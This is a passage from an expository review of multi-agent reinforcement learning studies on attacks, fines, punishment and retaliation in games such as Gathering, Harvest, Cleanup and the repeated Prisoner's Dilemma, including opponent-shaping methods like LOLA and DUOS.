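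The agents learn from a continually refreshed batch of recent experience. Leibo and colleagues compared batches of 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and agents with the larger batch attacked less. Their explanation is that more experience of a rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, so attacks become harder to land. In the calculation above, if an attacker needed 30 steps instead of 15 to land its two hits, its net gain from a 50-step removal would fall from 7 apples to 4. The agents would then be shooting less because their targets were harder to hit, so the decline would be little evidence about whether they had any reason to live in peace.

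Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, that larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity they tried. Hitting a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so the smaller networks probably attacked less at least partly because they couldn't learn how.

A second game supports this explanation. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third, and each capture brings a larger reward when both hunters are close by. Cooperation is the harder skill in this game because it requires coordination, while an agent hunting alone can ignore its partner. Larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack. If a larger network made agents more selfish, it should have reduced cooperation in both games. The larger networks seem to have gained the ability to carry out whichever behavior was harder.

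Leibo and colleagues did not separately test whether the small networks could aim, for example by giving them a stationary target, so the explanation rests on this comparison between games. The default networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and a more capable learner in the same world might well attack more often.

### Weaker attacks in an evolved population

The designer sets how long a victim is absent in Gathering, and how much damage an attack does in the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, where agents evolve without any reward function. Bejjani and colleagues tested three attack strengths in a water-covered world of 256 by 256 squares, with agents that could see their surroundings. An agent starts life with 5 health points (HP) and can have at most 10.

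| Attack strength | Damage | Hits needed to kill an agent with 10 HP | Hits needed to kill a newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 HP | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 5 HP | 2 | 1 |
| Quarter | 2.5 HP | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns follow from the rules if the victim does not heal between hits. Agents can use energy and water to recover slowly, so in practice a quarter-strength attacker may need more than four hits.

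An attack does no damage to the attacker and, like every action, uses only a little energy and water. Resting uses the least energy. The larger drawback is the time needed to collect the victim's resources, which drop onto the victim's square after a kill. The attacker has to move there and eat the energy, water and biomass (the material from which agents build offspring), with a separate action for each, and another agent may get there first.

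At full strength, agents attacked at about 1.4 per cent of steps, and roughly three in four attacks killed the victim. Together, these rates give about one death by attack per hundred agents at each step, or more than 40 in a population of about 4,200.

Halving the damage made attacks rarer, increased the population, and considerably reduced the number of killings per attack. Killings per attack fell partly because a weaker hit kills fewer targets. The fall in attacks does not follow automatically from weaker hits, and a shortage of targets cannot easily explain it, because the larger population should have put more potential victims within reach. Agents spent more of their time moving and eating, and living agents held a larger share of the world's biomass. Cutting the damage to a quarter continued these trends, but with smaller additional effects.

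The result agrees in direction with the one from Gathering, although the two studies used different learning methods and different kinds of prize. In both, attacks became more common when they did more harm, because the attacker profited from the harm. A removed rival in Gathering leaves its apples behind, and a dead rival in the study by Bejjani and colleagues leaves its body. Bejjani and colleagues plot only four runs for each strength and report that repeating a run with the same random seed does not reliably reproduce it, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size. Both studies show that making attacks more harmful is a poor way to prevent them. Neither varied what attackers themselves lose by attacking, so neither tests whether a penalty for attacking would work.

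Another comparison by Bejjani and colleagues comes a little closer to changing the attacker's cost. They started newborns with 1 HP instead of 5 and made healing less efficient. Agents attacked less often and moved slightly more, while the number of killings per attack stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that weak newborns have to concentrate on finding food in order to grow. If so, the attacker's cost rose because attacking took time away from foraging, even though the attack itself carried no added penalty. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the change also affected how long agents survived and how many there were.

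Less capable agents do not always attack less often. In a larger version of the same simulation, with a world of 512 by 512 squares, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see with agents that could not. Blind agents attacked on 4.5 per cent of steps, against 1.5 per cent for sighted agents, but killed only half as many agents per attack. In Gathering, by contrast, agents that were probably worse at aiming fired less. Bejjani and colleagues mention as a complication that blind agents sometimes bunched together, which may explain part of the difference between blind and sighted agents. Poor aim does not change attack counts in a predictable direction, so researchers need to record what the attacks hit as well as how many there were.

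### What attacks did for a shared orchard

In Gathering, an attack changes who gets the apples. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, it can also change how many apples there are, because a picked apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it.

| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

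In a well-stocked area, a picked apple grows back after about 10 steps on average. Where only one or two apples are left, it takes about 100, and a patch that agents pick bare stays bare until the episode ends. A single agent in a small orchard learned to harvest it efficiently without destroying it, but groups did not. After the peaceful opening phase of training, the agents in groups picked so efficiently that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

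The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, as the fighting over the last apples spread to times when apples were increasingly plentiful. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted through the whole episode. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the fighting, because a tagged agent picks nothing during its 25 steps out of the game. About one successful hit every 8 steps would keep 3 of 12 agents out at any given time, reducing the number of pickers by a quarter.

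To check this, they trained agents in the same orchard with tagging disabled. They measured sustainability as the average time in the episode at which agents collect their apples, which falls when the apples run out early. By the end of training, sustainability was considerably lower without tagging, and the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. Disabling tagging is this study's closest equivalent to a penalty so large that no agent would attack.

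The recovery does not make the armed orchard cooperative. Fighting reduced the number of pickers, which could explain the recovery even if the remaining agents picked no more carefully. Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks when they describe the outcome. Neither version produced agents that voluntarily shared the resource.

A further experiment gives a stronger reason for caution about penalizing attacks until agents stop making them. Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam. It learned to guard a particular part of the map and tag agents that entered. It moved less than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents mostly exhausted the rest of the map. In this case, harvesting with restraint benefited the armed agent because its attacks kept others from taking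 the apples it left.

Perolat and colleagues point out that people have reached territorial solutions too, both in real fisheries and in laboratory games. But their armed agent had an unusual advantage because its victims could not shoot back. To study equally armed agents, they gave all twelve a beam and built maps with walled regions. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. This equals 1 if every agent collects the same amount and about 0.08 if one agent collects everything.

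Equality was lower on maps where agents could keep others out more easily. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude the others took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no advantage. A fee that stopped agents from defending territory would presumably remove this source of inequality, but also the protection that territory gave the apple stock. The comparison without tagging used the open map, so it does not show how equal the outcome would have been on the walled maps.

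Perolat and colleagues mixed policies that tag with policies that do not, in different proportions, and compared the average harvests. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The average harvest, however, was highest when seven agents did not tag and the others did, so the group did best with some aggression but less than at equilibrium. The agents had learned these policies in a world where attacking carried no penalty, so the comparisons cannot show how agents would learn to harvest if attacking were penalized.

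An attacker in the orchard normally loses only time. The original rules accidentally allowed an exception, in which two agents that hit each other in the same step could both be removed from play. Attacking therefore carried a small risk of injury, but only if the target fired back. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), which reuses the orchard under the name Gathering, treats the double removal as an error and eliminates it. If one of the two agents now stays in play, an exchange of fire has a winner, and shooting becomes slightly more attractive. The change may be too small to matter, but it is easy to miss when comparing results from games that share a name.

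A moderate attack fee might reduce fighting below its equilibrium level and still protect the apples, but that would depend on which attacks it stopped. Shots fired while apples are still fairly plentiful do the most to prevent a collapse, since they reduce the number of pickers before the stock runs low. They also probably bring the attacker the least immediate benefit, because agents learned them more slowly than shots fired over the last few apples. A fee could therefore first stop the attacks that preserve the orchard, while fights over the remaining apples continued. Perolat and colleagues did not test a fee, and agents that faced one might learn to harvest differently from the start.

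## Experiments that put a price on harming others

In Harvest, an orchard much like that of Perolat and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues replaced the tagging beam with a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, enough to cancel out 50 apples. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses the same games but describes the user as losing the 1 point for firing, so in that version an agent loses it even when it misses.

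### What ordinary learners did with the fining beam

Agents have the same beam in a second game, Cleanup. In Harvest they cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, but in Cleanup they have to remove waste from an aquifer so that apples can grow in a separate field. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each episode starts with so much waste that none grow at all. Cleaning earns no points, so each of the five agents does best if it stays in the field while the others clean.

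The fining beam also changes what an attacker can gain. Unlike a tagged rival in Gathering, an agent hit by the fining beam stays in place and can keep picking, so the shooter gains nothing right away for the point it loses. Firing benefits the shooter only if the target behaves differently afterwards, for example by keeping away from the shooter's patch. A low number of shots in these games is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

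Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary agents with A3C, a standard algorithm in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. These agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Jaques and colleagues compared the ordinary agents' total rewards with those of agents that had an extra motive, either an aversion to inequality or a bonus for influencing their neighbors' actions.

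| Agents | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Rewarded for influence (three versions) | 166 to 392 | 588 to 1,073 |

The totals don't show how often agents fired, but they allow a rough guess for Harvest. A dozen hits would lose the group 612 points, more than the gap between the ordinary learners and the best agents. If the totals include fines, as a sum of rewards normally would, the ordinary learners were probably not hitting each other much by the end of training. They did badly because they picked too many apples, which the beam did not prevent.

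A high total reward doesn't prove cooperation either. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because those groups scored very well. The apples lasted longer with one fewer picker, much as they did in the earlier orchard when agents kept tagging each other out of play.

### Why a fee also discourages enforcement

An agent can use the fining beam to drive a peaceful neighbor off a patch or to punish a neighbor that is stripping the patch bare. Both uses carry the same fee, but their benefits differ. Suppose, for example, that punishing a greedy agent saves four apples, which the five agents later share equally. The punisher loses 1 point and gets back 0.8, so it is better off not firing. If an attack instead drives a rival away and wins the attacker four apples, the attacker keeps all four and is 3 points ahead after the fee.

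In this example, a fee of 1 stops agents from punishing but leaves attacks profitable. To stop the attacks, the designer would have to raise the fee above 4, well past the point where punishment ends. The same problem arises whenever attackers keep their gains and punishers share theirs. Fines also destroy points, because nobody receives the 50 that the target loses. A hit has to save more than 51 apples for the group to come out ahead, unless the threat of a fine is enough on its own.

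Punishing defectors reduces the punisher's own reward, so each agent does better if others do the punishing. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free rider benefits from other agents' cooperation without contributing, while a second-order free rider may cooperate but leaves others to punish defectors. If every agent does this, nobody punishes and defection becomes profitable again. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that punishing the non-punishers only recreates the problem at a higher level, since somebody then has to give up reward to punish them.

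Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien note in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* that the same problem arises without a point deduction when punishing takes time that an agent could have spent earning, as with the tagging beam. Learning makes the problem worse because the punisher loses points or time immediately, but benefits only after the target has been fined often enough to change its policy and the apples have had time to grow back. An independent learner has to connect the punishment to the later benefit through trial and error while four other agents are also changing their behavior.

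### Agents with a motive to punish

Hughes and colleagues left the fee alone and changed what the agents wanted. They gave each agent i a running total e_i of its recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, and let all agents see these totals. At each step, the agent's reward r_i became

r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where N is the number of agents and each sum runs over all the others. The first subtraction is a simple model of envy, because it grows when others earn more. The second is a model of guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

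With these values, envy can outweigh the fee. Suppose that one of five agents has a running total of 20 and the others have 10 each. Each of the four loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points to envy. If one of them hits the leader, the leader's total falls to −30 and the shooter's to 9. The shooter loses 1 point to the fee and about 4.2 to its remaining envy and guilt. Firing therefore leaves it about 7 points better off at that step, before anyone has changed how they pick apples.

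In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough for a large improvement. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to punishment arriving while the target is still overpicking, which makes the connection between the two easy to learn. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, possibly because a fined agent in Harvest only has to stop what it is doing, while one in Cleanup has to discover that it should go and clean. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, without punishment, but only if enough agents had it.

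The envious agents responded to high earnings, whatever their source. In Harvest, the agent earning the most at a given moment is often the one overpicking, so high earnings are easy to confuse with overpicking. The envious agents would impose the same fines on an agent that earned more by finding a distant patch.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* describes aggression with a different motive. In one set of runs, also in Harvest and with the same penalties, five agents formed a network, and each counted its neighbors' rewards as well as its own. The most connected agents usually ended up among the most aggressive and earned the least. In a network where one agent was linked to all four others, that hub's aggressiveness score, based on how often it fired, was 1.2 early in training, the lowest of the five. The score rose to 46.4 midway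 through training and settled at 16.6, while the others finished between 2.8 and 13.5.

The study interprets this as costly punishment that protected the apples. Another network, in which the outer agents were linked only to the hub, offers some support for this interpretation. The hub learned to punish in only two of five runs. In the other three, it held back while the outer agents fired at each other indiscriminately. This network had the lowest total reward of any network. Using shots fired to measure harm would therefore have ranked the helpful hubs as the most harmful.

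The penalties make this interpretation less certain, however. A hub that counts its neighbors' rewards should also count the 50 points a neighbor loses when hit, so each hit would lower the hub's total by 51 points. A hit would have to save a great many apples to make up for that. Most of the hub's shots may have missed and worked as warnings, or the shared rewards may not have included the penalties. Comparing what the targets were doing just before each shot would help test the interpretation.

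### Raising the cost of punishment

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, used a much simpler environment and systematically varied how many points the punisher and the punished lost. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbors and learned from its own rewards. In every round, each cooperator had a 20 per cent chance of punishing all the defectors next to it. For each punishment, the defector lost p points and the cooperator lost c.

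Without punishment, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose smoothly as the fine increased. When the cost was high, nearly all agents defected until the fine reached a threshold, and then cooperation jumped. At a cost of 0.4, a fine of 0.62 led to almost no cooperation, while a fine of 0.63 led to a great deal. Below the threshold, agents cooperated far less than they did without punishment.

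The payoffs explain the jump. The table shows an agent's expected payoff from one neighbor, given a 20 per cent chance of punishment.

| | The neighbor cooperates | The neighbor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −0.1 − 0.2c |
| Defect | 1.1 − 0.2p | 0 |

Once the fine exceeds 0.5, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. It still does better by defecting against a defector, and a higher cost c increases that advantage. Punishment therefore removes greed and increases fear, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Full cooperation and full defection can then both last, and the population's starting point affects which one it reaches.

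This produces hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on how the fine and the cost of punishing reached their current values. Zhao and colleagues fixed the fine at 1, raised the cost of punishing from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of that range, populations continued to cooperate or defect according to what they had been doing before. At a cost of 0.525, two runs with identical settings ended in opposite ways. Cooperation first declined in both, but in one, some cooperators formed clusters that grew until they dominated the grid.

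With a weak fine of 0.2, cooperation declined smoothly as the cost rose, so the change is not always abrupt. When it is, a designer who raises a price gradually in a peaceful population may get a different result from one who trains new agents at that price.

Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of harming others while keeping the harm constant, which in one respect comes close to testing an attack fee. Cooperation fell. But their agents never decided whether to punish. Every cooperator had to punish some of the time, so the cost worked as a tax on cooperation that agents could avoid only by defecting. No agent could harm a cooperator, so the model covers a fee's effect on enforcement but not on aggression.

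### Paying agents to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents choose whether to punish after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In populations of five, pairs of agents played ten rounds per episode. Under direct punishment, agents could punish their own partner, and under third-party punishment, they could punish a member of another pair. A separate network learned each kind of decision. The target always lost 3 points and the punisher always lost 10, but an agent that punished a defector also received bonus points. Two bonus schemes gave the following net results for the punisher.

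| | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes a defector | −3 | +2 |
| Punishes a cooperator | −10 | −10 |

Under Scheme 1, no population learned to punish, and none ended up cooperating. Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected that reputation might make up for the loss, because punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation and, in some versions, agents used reputations to choose their partners. Under Scheme 2, all the populations learned to cooperate.

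Only the payoff for punishing defectors changed between the schemes, so this is good evidence that the second-order free-rider problem can stop learning agents from punishing. The evidence about aggression is weaker, since agents lost 10 points for punishing a cooperator under both schemes. Despite this penalty, populations with direct punishment punished cooperators for a long period, and began to learn to distinguish them from defectors after about 140 episodes. Cooperation began to rise rapidly around episode 350.

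Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that the agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Populations that used both direct and third-party punishment had the highest rate of cooperation but the lowest total reward, because they had twice as many opportunities to punish the wrong agent. Direct punishment alone produced less cooperation and more reward.

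The payments avoid the difficulty with the fining beam by setting separate prices for attacks and sanctions, which requires an environment where the two can be distinguished. Defection is a labeled move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but picking an apple in Harvest can be harmless or destructive, depending on how many other apples remain nearby. A designer would have to write a rule to classify each pick.

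Schmid and colleagues removed the fee and gave the fine to the punisher. In each round, an agent chooses its own move and names a move to penalize. If its partner made that move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. Agents can penalize any move, including cooperation.

Schmid and colleagues tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a game where agents could contribute to a common fund. More than 90 per cent of agents cooperated when fines were large enough, but cooperation collapsed without fines. In the group of 64, with a fine of 160 points, about 50 agents cooperated and penalized defection. The others penalized cooperation, though about 10 of them cooperated themselves and only about 4 defected.

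With about 60 of 64 agents cooperating, an agent that penalizes cooperation collects roughly 150 points per round on average, and one that penalizes defection collects about 10. The 50 law-abiding agents could have earned far more by switching, so the outcome was not an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues found a similar lack of a stable equilibrium in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties. They suggest that learning settled down anyway because the agents explored less and less, starting with entirely random actions and ending with almost none. If the agents had kept exploring, more of them might have discovered that penalizing cooperators earned more.

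### Punishing by a fixed rule

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that assuming punishers profit is unrealistic. Their agents lose reward when they punish, but they follow a rule for when to do so. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It treats those actions as defections and punishes the worse ones more heavily. If past punishments have not reduced the other agent's defections, it punishes less often.

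Tang and colleagues tested the rule in a game where five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor by δ, an agent does better by contributing when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. They varied both the fine and the amount a punisher loses by imposing it from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1.

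| Fine for not contributing | Punisher's cost at which all agents contributed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 or more | 0 to 1.4 (every cost tested) |

The punisher's cost mattered far less than on Zhao and colleagues' grid, probably because contributors and non-contributors both follow the punishing rule here. On the grid, only cooperators punished, so an agent could escape the cost by defecting. In Tang and colleagues' derivation, the expected cost of punishing is part of the reward for both contributing and not contributing, so it cancels out. Agents also cannot decline to punish, so the rule avoids the second-order free-rider problem and leaves untested whether learners would solve it.

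Tang and colleagues also ran four games in simulated worlds. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is in the partner's color. Agents with the full method earned a total of 24.6. The total fell to 0.01 when the researchers replaced the trained defection detector with a random network, but hardly changed when they fixed the probability of punishment at 1. Among agents that all followed the rule, the total depended mostly on identifying the right target. Adjusting how often agents punished saved points only against opponents that ignored punishment.

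Ordinary learners that could punish mostly failed in these games, as they had in Harvest and Cleanup. Rewarding agents for punishing sometimes made things worse. Under one such method, both agents in the Coin Game learned to punish every action and stopped collecting coins. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary learning in the other three games, because agents pursued the rewards for punishing and neglected the task. Tang and colleagues measured success by rewards from the game itself, before subtracting fees and fines, so their totals may overstate the performance of any method whose agents keep punishing.

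### Fines for people and language models

People in laboratory games also respond to the size of a fine, though not always. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, had students play the snowdrift game, a form of Chicken, in groups of five. In the basic game, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both get home if either one shovels, so each would prefer the other to do it. In the experiment, a cooperator could pay 1 unit to fine all the defectors in their group, and the fine was 2 or 4 units. Keeping the punisher's cost constant let the researchers study how the targets reacted.

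When cooperation cost little, the most common group had three cooperators without punishment and four with either fine. The larger fine only reduced average payoffs. When cooperation cost a lot, the most common group had one cooperator without punishment, two with the small fine and three with the large one. The small fine increased cooperation but left average payoffs lower than with no punishment. A fine that is too small can therefore leave people worse off than no fine, as an attack fee can in the Hawk-Dove game when it doesn't stop the fighting.

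In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tested punishment among eight agents running on Llama 3, Meta's language model. The agents ate out in groups of four, each choosing a cheap or an expensive meal, and split the bill. Each agent had a written strategy. Some cooperated and punished defectors, some also punished those who failed to punish, one cooperated without punishing, and others defected until somebody punished them. After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy that agent's strategy.

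The researchers either set the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's own loss or let the model choose both amounts. Punishing strategies took over when the amounts were stated, but when the model chose them, the strategy of defecting until punished spread, and in one case took over by the second round. The model had apparently chosen punishments too weak to make defection unprofitable.

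This is weak evidence about whether a language model would pay to punish on its own initiative, because the agents were following instructions that told them what to do. A formula then determined which strategies spread. An agent that was 3 points behind the one it compared itself with had a 95 per cent chance of copying it, so differences in punishment costs quickly led to differences in behavior. There were only six runs of ten rounds each, one for each combination of starting strategies and prices, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary.

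### The missing test

None of these nine studies varies only the penalty for attacking while agents learn whether to attack and whom. That experiment is the one most needed to test the argument about costly aggression. Zhao and colleagues varied only the penalty for harming others, but their agents harmed only defectors and did so automatically. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents made their own choices, but the penalty for harming a cooperator stayed the same.

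Gathering would suit this experiment because attacks there are profitable and agents make them without any special motive. The researcher would charge a fee for every shot, raising it from zero, and keep the apples, the length of removals and the agents' networks the same. In the earlier illustration, a 50-step removal in the scarcest world brought the attacker a net gain of 7 apples. Since a removal takes two hits, attacks should stop being profitable at a fee of about 3.5 points per shot, or less if some shots miss. Agents that stopped attacking well below the predicted fee would either have some other reason for holding back or have failed to learn how profitable attacking was.

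Random exploration would complicate the measurement because, at 3.5 points per shot, an agent would lose more than 40 points per episode from accidental shots alone. The researcher would therefore need to switch exploration off before comparing rewards or counting shots. The hysteresis on the grid is also a reason to run the test in both directions, training some agents without a fee and then introducing one, and training others with a high fee and then removing it.

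The same test in the orchard could show which use of the beam disappears first. For each shot, the researcher would record whether the target was picking the last apples in a patch or taking them from a healthy one. If the fee mainly eliminated shots at agents stripping patches, it would weaken enforcement while leaving much of the aggression in place.

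## Restraint that other agents enforce

Attacking can reduce an agent's total reward even if the reward function doesn't penalize it, because other agents can respond. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both agents attack. If the same two agents play many rounds, each can retaliate against an attack, and the first attacker then loses some of its future rewards. That loss deters attacks only if the agents value future rewards enough.

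### The threat of retaliation

Suppose both agents use a policy that game theorists call grim trigger: hold fire until the other agent attacks, then attack in every later round. If neither ever attacks, each gets 3 points per round, with a discounted value of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that breaks the peace gets 5 points once and 1 point in every round after that, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding fire is at least as good if

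3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Discount factor γ | Value of keeping the peace | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

At γ = 0.9, an agent that attacks ends up 16 points worse off, although the designer added no penalty. Not attacking fits the definition of restraint, because each agent would gain by attacking if the other did not retaliate.

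The threat is believable because the victim gains by carrying it out. Against an agent that will keep attacking, fighting back earns 1 point per round and holding fire earns 0. An agent with the fining beam, by contrast, had to give up a point to punish. With only two agents, the victim also cannot leave the punishing to someone else, so the second-order free-rider problem does not arise.

Milder or slower retaliation deters only more patient agents. Under tit-for-tat, an agent repeats whatever its partner did in the previous round. The partner can then alternate between attacking and holding fire, earning 5, 0, 5, 0, which earns more than constant restraint if γ is below 2/3. If a victim using grim trigger takes k rounds to respond, deterrence requires γ^k ≥ 0.5. The longest delay that still deters attack is 68 rounds at γ = 0.99, but only 6 at γ = 0.9.

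### Why independent learners miss it

Peace is only one equilibrium. Two agents that attack in every round are also in equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, because neither gains by stopping alone.

Independent learners usually start closer to that second equilibrium. Early in training, an agent's partner holds fire about half the time, whatever the agent does. Against such a partner, holding fire earns 1.5 points per round on average and attacking earns 3, so both agents tend to learn to attack before either learns to retaliate. Once both attack most of the time, an agent that tries holding fire usually gets 0, and it rarely sees what a peaceful partner would do next. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe this as a problem of reaching the right equilibrium, made worse because each agent's partner changes as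 it learns.

Independent learners also have little incentive to retaliate to deter future attacks. If retaliation leads a partner to attack less after its next update, the learner's own update does not credit the retaliation for that change.

### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues addressed this with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected reward when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent expects its partner to make an update Δθ₂ that raises the partner's own reward, so it changes θ₁ to increase

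V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Because Δθ₂ depends on how the first agent behaves, a policy that rewards peace and punishes attacks now gets credit for making the partner more peaceful. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's drawbacks: it assumes that the agent knows its partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates, and accounts for only the partner's next update. M-FOS, a 2022 method, aims to influence the partner's whole course of learning over many episodes.

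In a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, the designer builds something close to "return good for good and harm for harm" into the learning rule and leaves the environment's rewards unchanged. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's usual behavior in the same situation. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method adds a term that multiplies an agent's own past advantages by the advantage its current action gives others. An agent that has done well so far therefore favors actions that help the others, and one that has done badly favors actions that hurt them. The method is supposed to work with more than two agents and with partial information. However, it failed the reproduction checks in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which left it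 out of its comparison.

An agent that can influence its partner's learning can teach the partner restraint in order to exploit it. Lee and colleagues trained a network, called DUOS, to adjust an agent's policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They then paired it with a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 matches. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, those rates give DUOS about 4.4 points per round and its partner about 0.6, less than the 1 point the partner would get if both always attacked. When the researchers used DUOS's final policy from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so DUOS had evidently drawn its partner into cooperating by changing its own behavior over time.

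DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself, with both agents holding fire in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall and 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. However, in training against copies, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the pair's average reward, which weakens the result as evidence of cooperation between self-interested agents. Hughes and colleagues had objected to joint rewards of this kind. Agents from separate training runs also cooperated, so cooperation did not depend on meeting an exact copy. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned no shaping and behaved like an ordinary learner.

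Training partners seem to affect whether shaping leads to exploitation or cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports an experiment in a simplified version of Cleanup, the waste-clearing game. Agents that trained only with naive learners learned to shape them, while agents that trained with both naive learners and other shapers learned to cooperate. An agent trained by the same method also got an M-FOS agent to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with average rewards of 0.853 for M-FOS and 0.850 for its partner.

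### Working out who the partner is

Weis and colleagues get agents to cooperate without giving them any model of how others learn. Their agents play 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1. With these payoffs, grim trigger again requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. Each agent's network has a memory of earlier rounds, so the agent can adapt to its partner during an episode while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

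Agents played half of their training episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Five random numbers defined the fixed strategy by setting its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used A2C, a standard algorithm, or a new algorithm that predicts how the game will continue.

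Two changes to the training ended the cooperation. When agents trained only against other learners, they all learned to defect. The same happened when the researchers kept the random strategies but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. The payoffs, the number of rounds and the means of retaliation were the same in all three versions.

Weis and colleagues explain this by running the process in stages:

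1. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the frozen agent while keeping the larger share of the rewards.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights.

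The explanation accounts for both failures. An agent that already knows its partner's identity has no need to adapt during play, and when an agent doesn't adapt, its partner has nothing to gain from threats or inducements. The third stage is the least secure. The two extorters became cooperative when trained with the new algorithm, but with A2C, depending on the random seed, some pairs began to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

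Partway through training, the resulting agents defected heavily once they had identified a partner whose fixed strategy did not resemble tit-for-tat. They held back only from partners that would retaliate, as the theory predicts for restraint that depends on retaliation. A designer who tested the agents only against each other would miss this defection.

The game's fixed length is another complication. A fully rational agent would defect in round 100 because no later cooperation is at stake. Its partner would expect that and defect in round 99, and the same reasoning leads to defection in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave as if the game had no end. That may well be true, but a more capable agent that can count the rounds might not cooperate in the same environment.

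### A designer who controls only some of the agents

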